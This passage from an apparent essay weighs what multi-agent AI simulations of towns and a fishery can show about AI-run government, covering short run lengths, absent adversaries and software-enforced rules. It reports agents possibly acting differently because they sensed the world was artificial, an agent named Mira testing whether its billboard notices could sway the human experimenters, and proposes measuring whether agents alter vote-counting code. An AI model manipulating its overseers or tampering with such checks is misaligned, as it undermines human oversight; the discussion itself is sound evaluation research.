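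Unlike a real state, the towns and the fishery had no human residents, so their survival is some evidence of persistence and robustness but none of responsiveness. A community of agents could pass every test Rehm set while the people outside it went hungry. Researchers could add simulated citizens. In *PoliticalSim*, Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to stand in for voters and legislators in seven countries. The agents reproduced some patterns known from political science, but the researchers say it is unclear how far language models can copy human political behaviour, so a simulated pensioner accepting a pension cut is weak evidence that a real one would.

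The agents in the towns began with empty memories and equal resources, whereas states inherit debts, feuds and old promises. The runs also lasted only 15 days. If crimes in a town happened at random, once every five days on average, the town would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting through 15 days without one, so a single peaceful run can't rule out a rate of about 70 crimes a year. To be equally confident that a town's risk of collapse was below 1 per cent a year, researchers would need about 300 simulated years without a collapse. They could run 7,300 towns for 15 days each, but that would miss any fault that takes years to develop, such as gradual drift away from the founders' aims.

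No foreign army, hostile hacker or dishonest contractor put the five towns' governments under pressure either. The software behind the towns can simulate phishing, impersonation or a sudden shortage, but the comparison varied only the models. The agents may also have behaved differently because they could tell that their world was artificial. Mira, an agent in the mixed town, began testing whether its notices on the town billboard could influence the humans running the experiment.

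A failure in a simulation is therefore more informative than a success. If nine agents overlook patients in a simple task, a government has reason to check its own teams for the same fault. But 15 days without trouble in a simulation don't justify putting agents in charge of a police force. Simulations are also useful for comparing rules. Before the health ministry lets agents award contracts, it could run the same 1,000 simulated tenders with and without a safety lead, include bidders who cheat, and count how many bad ambulances the agents buy in each case.

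None of the simulated communities was completely unregulated, because software beyond the agents' control enforced the basic rules. In the fishery, the agents could not create fish by majority vote, and in the towns, a proposal with 60 per cent support always failed. In an AGI-controlled state, the agents would maintain the computers that count the votes and keep the accounts. Researchers could simulate this by giving the agents access to the vote-counting program and recording how often they change it.
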